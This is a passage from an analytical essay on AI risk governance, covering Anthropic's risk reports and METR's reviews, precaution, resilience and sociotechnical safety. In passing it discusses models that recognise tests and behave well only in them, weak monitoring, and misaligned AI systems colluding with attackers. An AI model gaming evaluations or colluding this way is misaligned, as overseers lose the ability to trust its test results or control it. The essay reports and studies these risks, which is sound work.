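Some invented numbers show how much depends on the way these claims fit together. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and that each is what someone who began at even odds would conclude from that evidence alone. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

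1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/36

or a probability of about 3%. If they all rest on the same observations, the answer stays near 20%. They probably overlap, since a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would mislead several lines of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that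 Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk rating that relies on a model's limited ability holds only until models improve, and Anthropic's ratings have already begun to rise. In its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models, and admitted errors in training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable in a more capable system. By August the rating for misalignment had risen to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security aspects, reports that the company had also discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

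Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for a second review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be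 true, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

METR's reviews are valuable because they test whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from the evidence, but METR was not asked to decide whether a "low" risk of catastrophe is low enough. Anthropic chose the threats to assess, wrote the thresholds, revised two of them between its February and August reports, and decided what the conclusion would mean for its business. American nuclear regulators expect a large release of radioactivity to have less than a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year. Nobody can say whether Anthropic's "low" is stricter or looser than that. Using a word may be more honest than giving a number based on so little data, but two readers could endorse the report while meaning very different things by "low".

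It is also unclear what would happen if the verdict were worse. Calvin accused the company of abandoning earlier commitments in the third version of its policy, which had required it to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were under control. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility. A company in a fast-moving field does need some flexibility, but a threshold that it can revise when compliance becomes burdensome offers little protection to anyone else. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify, and wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then help write common standards. Cotra expects these scientists to weigh safety against speed very differently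 from employees, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they have much less to gain from haste.

### Whose values?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a similar objection to the academic study of existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field and considered it vital. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", rests on three beliefs that few people share: that humanity should transcend its biological limits through technology, that a world is better in proportion to the number of happy lives in it, and that effects on the far future matter most.

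These beliefs even affect how the harm is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts any permanent failure to fulfil humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, which could include a peaceful world that gave up advanced technology for ever. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from what kind of future would be best. They also feared that people who believed the stakes were so enormous would recommend dangerous measures, such as global surveillance, without asking those who would have to live under them.

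Even when people agree on the probability of a catastrophe, differences in their values can greatly change the threshold they accept. Suppose a new AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Someone who counts only those people expects 800,000 deaths. Someone who also counts 100 trillion people who might otherwise live in the future expects a loss of about 10 billion lives, and would demand a far lower probability. A third person believes that the system would prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year. By that person's figures, a seven-week delay would lead to about 800,000 deaths, as many as the risk itself. All three could read the same risk report and reach different verdicts, and better evidence about the probability would not settle their disagreement.

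Defenders of the field reply that people don't need unusual values to want to avoid extinction. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis that considers only the present generation. They added that democratic governments should not spend more for the sake of the far future than their citizens are willing to pay. This answers Cremer and Kemp on whether to take extinction seriously, but not on how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, which the three people in the example still disagree about.

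Another reply is that explicit thresholds make value judgements easier to see. Everyone who approves a technology accepts some risk, and opponents can challenge a published limit of 1 in 10,000. Kaminski and others could criticise the food regulators' factor of 100 because it was a number, which partly supports this reply. But people also needed to know that someone had chosen the number, and the agencies Wagner describes concealed that.

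Experts are also necessary at some stage. In the surveys of extinction risk, people's answers changed enormously with the phrasing of the question, which suggests that a public vote on a numerical limit might reflect little except the wording of the ballot. But those surveys asked people to estimate a probability, a task Starr gave to technologists. People who cannot estimate the chance of a reactor accident may still know whether they would live beside a reactor so that a distant city can have cheap electricity.

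Public deliberation can also go wrong. In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified crops, with hundreds of meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. Most participants had chosen to take part, and they were much more hostile to the crops than a representative sample of the public. Random selection helps, but whoever writes the briefing papers still has a lot of influence. Consultations also favor companies, because they can attend every one and a depot manager looking for work cannot.

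HSE set its limits through a process that involved both experts and the public. After a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so the next year, invited comment, and issued a revised version in 1992. Officials chose the numbers, but they explained them as judgements and had to defend them in public.

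A similar process for frontier AI would face a problem that was smaller at Sizewell. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people in countries that had no part in approving the model and received little of its benefit. California's legislature answers to Californians, and Anthropic's directors answer mainly to its shareholders and to the public mission the company has set itself.

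## Mitigation that repairs the system without asking whether to use it

Once assessors judge a risk too high, they look for ways to reduce it. Selecta, the invented company behind the hiring program, retrained the program, which cut the number of women who lose an interview from about 300 a year to 150. Critics object that risk managers prefer technical fixes like this one even when the problem is how people and organisations behave. They also say that risk managers assume somebody will use the system.

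A company can answer one objection without answering the other. If Northfield, the employer, taught its managers to question the program's rankings, it would change their behaviour but still be using the program. If it instead dropped the program and did nothing else, the managers would hire as they always had.

### Solutionism and techno-correctionism

The term "technosolutionism" goes back to Evgeny Morozov's book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), which attacks "solutionism". In an extract published by Policy Options, Morozov takes the word from architecture and town planning, where it is an insult for impressive but narrow answers to complicated problems. Solutionists, in Morozov's sense, assume they already know what the problem is. Sometimes there is no problem, because the inefficiency or ambiguity they want to remove is useful.

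One of Morozov's examples is an online course that grades students by averaging marks given by five random classmates. This produces grades cheaply, but if students learn to think by getting detailed responses from a teacher, it solves the wrong problem. It may also lead administrators who are short of money to stop paying for teachers. Morozov does not advocate inaction, and admits that his argument resembles the conservative complaint that reforms backfire, achieve nothing or endanger earlier gains.

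In *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame*, Eaglin (2021) describes a "techno-correctionist" tendency among legal scholars. The main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which some American judges consult at sentencing. Scholars have debated how to make the predictions transparent and fair, and how to present them so that judges follow them. Eaglin objects that this debate treats the law as a regulator of technology and overlooks how the law created the conditions in which courts want such software. Most of these programs rely on criminal records, especially arrests, because the data are cheap and easy to get, although their use has serious racial implications. A more accurate program would still treat an arrest as a fact about the defendant rather than about the police. Eaglin wants the public to decide whether to use arrest data at all.

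Kaminski applies the term to risk regulation because, according to the summary in Lawfare, lawmakers who adopt such regulation have already chosen to develop and use AI rather than take a more precautionary approach. Eaglin treats use less as a yes-or-no question. A later article, *Racializing Algorithms* (2023), rejects the idea that the law can only tinker with algorithms or help abolish them.

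### Three remedies for one hiring program

Eaglin also discusses the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, who argues that biased hiring software is partly a failure of employment law. American courts defer heavily to employers, and the law lets employers reject people for poor "cultural fit". A program trained on such decisions reproduces them, and correcting the program doesn't change the law.

A technical fix can miss bias elsewhere in the hiring process. Suppose employers offer jobs to one in five of the men they interview but only one in ten equally qualified women. The 150 women who regain an interview after the retraining would get 15 jobs, compared with 30 at the men's rate. Selecta can truthfully report that it has removed half of the bias in its shortlists, but the women would get the other 15 jobs only if employers changed how they interview, for instance by asking every candidate the same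 questions and scoring the answers against written criteria.

Employers could also stop ranking people by machine. Recruiters could read every application, or check who meets the minimum requirements and draw lots for interviews. A lottery would save recruiters much of their time without predicting who will do well. Selecta's assessors are unlikely to suggest it, because Selecta sells rankings.

The people who write the risk register therefore limit the remedies in it, and the law can limit them further. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers only risks that a provider can reduce through the system's design or technical information, so it excludes an interviewer's prejudice. Here legislators, as well as engineers, have steered risk management towards technical fixes.

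### The argument for sociotechnical safety

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made a similar complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), arguing that the technical agenda of AI safety research was inadequate. Large companies were reportedly investing in the field while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and the British government had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce. Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it.

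At a Stanford workshop that November, Lazar argued that the best hope of setting a goal such as "safety" is to combine technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power, according to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). A technical team can make a model follow instructions, but whether this makes people safer depends on who gives the instructions and what they stand to gain.

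At the same workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew a related conclusion from a mathematical result about systems whose target leaves out some of the things their owner cares about. Under fairly mild assumptions, a system that pursues such a target hard enough sacrifices whatever the target omits, and the owner can end up much worse off than before. Hadfield-Menell then replaced the omitted things with omitted people. The mathematics stays the same, so people whose interests the designers ignore suffer actual losses rather than just missing out on the benefits. Members of the audience replied that the proof treats the interests as independent of one another, whereas pursuing one group's goals may also help another if their interests overlap.

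In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger use older technologies to argue that governments need more than technical experts to make AI safe. Car engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died at higher rates. During the Covid pandemic, pulse oximeters often failed to detect dangerously low oxygen in patients with darker skin. These examples support the argument, but knowledge about people often leads to a better technical fix instead of replacing it. The obvious remedies here are better dummies and better sensors.

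The same is true of some work on language models. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that safety also requires organisational and institutional measures, but welcomes a newer training method in which raters see the consequences an answer would have before they rate it.

Few officials would reject the general idea. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes NIST's own statement that AI systems are "inherently socio-technical". The harder question is how much of the effort should be technical.

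### Casper on institutions and on who gains

The AI researcher Stephen Casper thinks the balance is badly wrong. His *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) addresses people who work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to serve their operators' goals and intentions. Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if AI's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe and everyone who controls a powerful system is benevolent and responsible. He expects the technology to spread, so that some operators will be malicious or reckless. Nuclear weapons, for example, reliably do what their owners want, but the world is still in danger because of its institutions.

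Better alignment could increase the danger by making AI more useful to malicious people and speeding up its development. Casper would therefore prioritize building governments' ability to oversee AI, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. This work would never be finished, whereas many researchers expect one decisive period in which humanity either solves alignment or fails.

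Casper also asks who benefits from treating safety as a technical problem. AI companies acknowledge catastrophic risks but mostly describe them as alignment problems. Solving those problems could earn the companies trillions of dollars and give them enough power to rival the democratic institutions that are supposed to restrain them. Researchers in the field have technical training and also tend to profit from new technology. These incentives are good reasons to suspect that the field overrates technical work, but they don't show that the technical problem is unimportant.

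In the comments under Casper's essay, an alignment researcher objects that people in the field talk about governance all the time, and that safety requires both alignment and governance. The commenter compares alignment to the equipment of high-containment laboratories. Inventing that equipment was not a waste of time, even though some virologists still study dangerous viruses without it. In the commenter's view, one group should improve the equipment, another should persuade laboratories to use it, and a third should argue against doing the riskiest research.

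Casper agrees that alignment methods are worth having, but thinks the existing ones are more likely than not good enough already. Much of the disagreement depends on this claim, which the Hugging Face break-in has made harder to defend. METR's reviewers also attributed the low risk at Anthropic more to the models' limited abilities than to alignment training.

Another commenter doubts that the institutional problem will last, arguing that AI systems much smarter than people would transform institutions within a few decades and make today's coordination problems obsolete. Casper considers such a transformation unlikely and warns that people can use the expectation of it to justify harmful actions.

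### Where official frameworks intervene

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang compare official frameworks in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They ask what each framework protects, who has to act, and when. The table summarises their comparison.

| Framework | What it protects | Who must act | Where they intervene |
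|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rights, safety, democracy, the environment | Providers and deployers, mostly without outside evaluators | High-risk systems and general-purpose models; some uses banned |
| US guidance to federal agencies (2024, reissued 2025) | Rights and safety | The agencies, which must consult affected people | Each specific use of AI |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Safety and trustworthiness | Everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or uses AI | Context, data, model and output |
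| Research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (2025) | Security, for instance against cyber misuse | Mainly model developers | Mostly the model |
| US voluntary commitments (2023) | Rights and safety | The 15 companies that signed | Mostly the model: adversarial testing, sharing information on risks, guarding model weights |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Society, against systemic risks from online services | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The service, its algorithms and how people use it |

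The frameworks vary more than a general charge of technosolutionism suggests. The Digital Services Act and the guidance to federal agencies both cover how people use a technology. The agency guidance also names risks that agencies must address. President Biden's administration wrote that guidance, and President Trump's kept its approach.

Mulligan and colleagues are more worried about risk management in practice. NIST's 2023 framework covers organisations as well as technology, but the agency's later guidance has focused on technical matters such as the misuse of models. When the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they relied mainly on standard industry benchmarks.

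Mulligan and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call "if-then" thinking. Assessors start from something a model can do, work out how it might lead to harm, and look for a safeguard. Mulligan and colleagues want them to start from the harm and trace it back through everything that contributes to it. They cite Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The levees around New Orleans failed, and the authorities later built a flood-control system for $14.5 billion. But run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths.

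Later events support both sides. When Hurricane Ida struck in 2021, the new defences worked as designed. But another part of the system, the power supply, failed, and most of the storm's deaths in New Orleans came from heat during the long blackout.

The essay's main AI example is sexual imagery created or shared without the consent of the person depicted. In 2024, several model developers promised to remove nude images from the training data of some models. Payment firms agreed to help cut off businesses that profit from the abuse, and Microsoft agreed to test removing reported images from its search results. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, requires platforms to remove such images when a victim notifies them. Mulligan and colleagues think that charities working with victims should help decide what counts as abuse, because they have independence and expertise that AI companies lack.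 Their account of how technical and social measures can fit together is persuasive, but it includes no figures on whether the abuse has declined.

Better measurements exist for some purely technical fixes, including one that the essay cites. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They attacked these models by training them on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (fragments of words). That was over ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after training could withstand, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with the question, and the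 experiment measured what models know, not how many biological attacks occur. Even so, the results are strong evidence against dismissing technical fixes, and they come partly from Casper, who thinks the field relies on such fixes too much.

Mulligan and colleagues recommend that deployers, such as Northfield, assess their particular uses of AI and bring in outside experts. An assessor at Northfield could at least notice what happens in interviews. But these proposals would mainly widen the choice of remedies for a system already in use. They include much less guidance on how to decide whether to use it.

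### Bans and limits on training

Pi, in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, accuses AI safety researchers of studying how to make artificial general intelligence safe without asking whether to build it, as if somebody were bound to. By artificial general intelligence, Pi means AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Pi thinks the belief that it is inevitable could be self-fulfilling, and wants the public to discuss whether such AI is desirable and how to prevent it if it is not. Pi cites nuclear weapons and human embryo research as precedents in which governments and scientists limited the research itself. The embryo precedent is more encouraging, because many countries have kept for decades to a rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, while nine states have acquired nuclear weapons. But powerful AI has an important similarity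 to nuclear weapons, which is that rival governments want it.

The presumption of use is not universal, however. The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses since February 2025. They include collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may therefore use a program to rank applicants but not to infer their emotions from a video interview.

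These bans, the EU's clearest refusals to allow uses of AI, came from politics rather than from estimates of probability and severity, although officials place them in a top tier called "unacceptable risk". The European Commission's 2020 white paper proposed requirements for high-risk AI but no list of bans. In January 2021, more than sixty civil society groups asked the Commission for "red lines", and its draft law that April contained a short list of bans. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to lengthen the list and to ban live facial recognition in public places outright. National governments wanted the technology for their police, and the resulting bargaining produced the exceptions in the final law.

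In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader ban. Their bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would reach systems already in use. The bill's supporters are worried about risk, but they want Congress to decide in advance that nobody may build this kind of AI, rather than have each system assessed and ban those that fail.

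In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a plan that keeps risk assessment at the centre. He wants assessments and outside testing to be mandatory for the leading developers, and wants the government to have the power to block risky training. That power goes well beyond repairing a finished model. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and under his plan developers could continue unless someone found a reason to stop them, whereas the Sanders bill would stop them without a finding about any particular model.

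### When an assessment ends in refusal

Defenders of risk management can point out that an assessment may conclude that nobody should use a system. Schuett read the draft AI Act as requiring this conclusion when a provider cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The strength of this defense depends mostly on how often assessments reach that conclusion.

The best-documented case comes from Amsterdam, which developed a program called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the program used 15 data points and learned from past applications, and an employee examined each application it selected. The city analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth. According to a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, summarised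 by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, tests revealed bias, so the city revised the program. It then tried the new version on real applications, found that some biases remained, including one against women, and abandoned the program.

Amsterdam first tried to repair the program and decided against using it only after the repair failed. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project much earlier. But the register entry shows that the city had promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its residents, so it could still reject the program. The city also planned to use the program rather than sell it, so it could go back to relying on caseworkers without losing revenue. Selecta is in a much worse position to make the same decision.

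Companies do sometimes refuse to build or deploy a system. Amazon gave up its recruitment program after finding that it marked women down. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

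Nobody knows how common such decisions are. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Some agencies doubted that their systems worked, while others faced lawsuits or public criticism. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch national system for detecting welfare fraud because it violated the right to private life. These cases show that refusal is possible, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many systems public bodies assessed and then used. Companies have even less reason to publish the projects they abandon.

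### What refusal costs

People who refuse a technology keep the risks of whatever they use instead. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests but let a competitor, Waymo, continue. In 2025 a team led by Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes per mile. Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, but the difference is large. If Arizona had permanently banned self-driving cars, it would have prevented some accidents but lost the chance to prevent many more.

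Human recruiters are not a neutral alternative to a hiring program either. In a study published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. Men and women heard back at about the same rate on average, but some companies clearly favoured men and others favoured women.

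For a woman looking for work, this variation may be an argument for dropping Selecta's program, since she can apply to a company that does not discriminate against her. But at a company that favours men, the retrained program might treat her better than the recruiters would. Selecta's risk register covers only the program, so Northfield cannot use it to find out whether its own recruiters favour men. It would have to test them with paired applications, as Selecta tested the program.

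## Alternatives to risk management, and the case for doing more of it

Selecta's risk register leaves out Northfield's recruiters because Selecta wrote it to cover its own product. A different law could make Selecta prove that the program is fair before selling it, pay the women it harms, or accept a limit on bias that applicants had helped to set. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens list four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, restricting it as a precaution, relying on liability, and relying on resilience, which is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kaminski notes that they recommend a mixture that suits the technology. Critics of risk management usually favour one of the other three approaches or want the public to have more say. Some specialists conclude instead that AI companies have never done risk management properly.

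### Making the developer prove safety

Precaution makes the most difference when evidence is missing.

| What the evidence shows | If the regulator must prove harm | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| The product is safe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Nobody can tell | Allowed | Not allowed |
| The product is harmful | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The two rules differ only in the middle row, but most new technologies start there. If Selecta had to prove safety, the blank in its severity column would keep the program off the market, so Selecta would have a reason to fill it in. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) argues for shifting the burden of proof in large part because firms then learn that they must research the dangers of their own products.

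Requiring regulators to show evidence of risk before they can act can reward companies for not looking for it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order tests. Congress loosened that requirement in 2016.

Drug approval is the best-known example of precaution. In 1960 an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing because the company had not supplied enough evidence of safety. While it looked for more, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had handed out samples. Kelsey had not predicted birth defects, and nobody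 had listed them as a possible harm, but the burden of proof delayed approval long enough for doctors to discover them. Precaution can therefore give some protection against unknown unknowns, which an assessment of listed harms cannot.

Several legal scholars want something similar for AI. Andrew Tutt has proposed an "FDA for Algorithms", and Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale have proposed a system close to licensing. Kaminski also counts regulatory sandboxes as a light form of precaution. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product under supervision, and the regulator does not enforce some rules.

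A licensing authority would still have to decide what counts as safe enough. Selecta could submit its 2,000 pairs of applications, and public officials would then have to judge, like Selecta's assessors, whether 150 lost interviews a year are too many, though the officials would have no program to sell.

Safety is also much harder to prove for a general-purpose AI model than for a drug. A drug company tests a specific dose against a specific illness, while people use a language model for purposes its developer never considered. A clean test record is weak evidence that disastrous answers are extremely rare, especially if the model can recognise tests. If the authority required stronger proof, its licensing rule would amount to a ban.

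### Sunstein's objection and the replies

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the more basic objection that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. In the hiring example, the principle would rule out both the program and the recruiters, since either might discriminate. It would also rule out a lottery, which might give a dangerous job to someone who cannot do it safely.

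Sunstein argues that people who find the principle helpful have looked at only some of the risks. They may notice the harm a new drug could do and overlook the patients who will die without it. His criticism resembles Wagner's complaint about the science charade, because both describe someone choosing between risks and presenting the choice as if it followed from a rule.

Weak versions of the precautionary principle avoid the objection. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". Sunstein accepts such principles. But the Rio version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and it gives little help in deciding what to do.

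A stronger reply is that a company can meet a burden of proof without eliminating all risk. The FDA approves poisonous cancer drugs when companies show that the drugs do more good than harm. Similarly, Selecta could get a licence by showing that its program discriminates less than the recruiters it would replace. Officials would have to consider the risks on both sides, as Sunstein wants, but Selecta would have to pay for the research.

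This reply avoids the paralysis, but waiting can still do harm. In October 1988, when there was still almost no treatment for AIDS, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency adopted a rule that let it approve drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. The burden of proof stayed on the companies, but the agency accepted weaker proof where delay was especially deadly.

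Philosophers have also tried to narrow the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner (2006), drawing on John Rawls, recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome only when nobody has reliable probabilities, the other options could have unacceptable results, and people care fairly little about the gains they would give up by playing safe. Few everyday decisions meet all these conditions, so the rule does not forbid everything. Sunstein later endorsed a similar principle limited to catastrophes.

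Frontier AI plausibly meets the conditions about probability and unacceptable outcomes, but people disagree about whether it meets the condition about gains. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and prevent millions of deaths a year cares a great deal about the benefits that a pause would delay. The rule also fails if both options could end in catastrophe, and some opponents of strict AI licensing believe they could.

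### Wildavsky and the case for resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people rely too much on what he called anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers. He contrasted it with resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers and recover from them. His opening example is jogging. A run briefly raises the chance of a heart attack, but regular running lowers it overall, so someone who avoided running because of the brief danger would end up less safe. He thought that societies also become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them, and that they stop learning if nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error.

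Wildavsky thought anticipation works when people know which danger is coming and can do something about it. When they don't know, he preferred to build up resources that are useful in almost any emergency, such as money, knowledge and spare capacity.

The invented register from the discussion of unknown unknowns shows the attraction of limiting the damage from any event. Its listed events cost an average of €0.2 million a year and its unlisted events €1 million. Halving the frequency of every listed event saves €0.1 million a year. Suppose the company instead pays for backups, spare staff and a practised emergency plan, and these reduce the damage from any event by a fifth. They save €0.24 million a year without anyone having to foresee the unlisted events. But the emergency plan saves nothing if an unlisted event bankrupts the company on the first day.

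Narayanan and Kapoor apply this approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world because factories and offices had to reorganise before they could benefit. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have time to notice problems and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that forecasts of catastrophe are too unreliable to justify policy, and resilience appeals to them partly because it doesn't depend on those forecasts.

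Most of the policies they recommend are meant to be useful however AI develops. They include protecting the free press and labour markets, training government staff, requiring companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers, and helping defenders adopt AI. They also want safeguards placed where attacks would do damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a criminal, but a mail filter can catch a phishing message and a browser can block the fake website it links to.

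Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who controls the technology, such as licences for building powerful models and bans on releasing models openly. They think such rules are hard to enforce and make society brittle. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as computer worms did when most offices ran Microsoft Windows. They would cautiously promote competition and open models, although they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

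Resilience answers the criticism about unknown unknowns better than any of the other proposals, but it does much less for the depot manager. A society can only respond to harms that somebody notices, and although a labour market can easily absorb the loss of 300 interviews a year, the women who lose them may find it harder to recover.

### Harms that leave no second chance

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor point by point. It accepts that monitoring and downstream defences are valuable while AI systems remain close to human ability. The group disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about what comes next. It expects that within two to ten years AI systems will begin to improve themselves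 and will become far more capable than they expect. The post also challenges resilience more directly, warning that people may get "exactly one chance" to handle the greatest danger, because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone or permanently removes them from power.

The group also doubts that spreading AI widely helps defenders. If the defenders' AI systems are misaligned too, they may cooperate with the attackers' systems. Wide distribution could also slow an emergency response. By analogy, the group suggests that a government trying to cut off a terrorist organisation's money would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

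The two sides also disagree about how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fields such as criminal justice and insurance, where organisations still use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. These findings are compatible, because an institution can be slow to buy a tool that its staff already use. The doctors' example is more worrying for defenders of resilience, because an institution can hardly prepare for the failure of a tool it doesn't know its staff rely on.

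The group is also persuasive about uncertainty. In early March 2020, some commentators regarded a global pandemic as speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. By the time there was proof, the easiest precautions were no longer available. However, one pandemic does not show how often speculative dangers turn out to be real, and the group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay published about a year after Narayanan and Kapoor's, discusses many of the same issues with newer evidence.

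The argument from irreversible harm refutes the idea that resilience is enough on its own, but it does not establish that such harm is likely or which precautions would prevent it. In practice, the two camps support many of the same measures. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models during and after training, and that nobody should let current AI systems control critical systems on their own. They also agreed that AI matching the best human experts at almost everything will not be a normal technology if it arrives within a decade.

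Resilience and risk management also overlap more than Wildavsky's contrast suggests. Ansell's *The AI Two-Step*, a short post by the director of the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, discusses Carl Macrae's study of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Macrae found weak supervision, too little safety expertise and no formal system for managing safety, and concluded that regulators should build the capacity for resilience as well as reduce sources of risk. The second operator whom Uber removed from its cars would have served both purposes, because a person watching the road can guard against hazards already identified and react to ones nobody anticipated.

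### Liability and the losses nobody can pay

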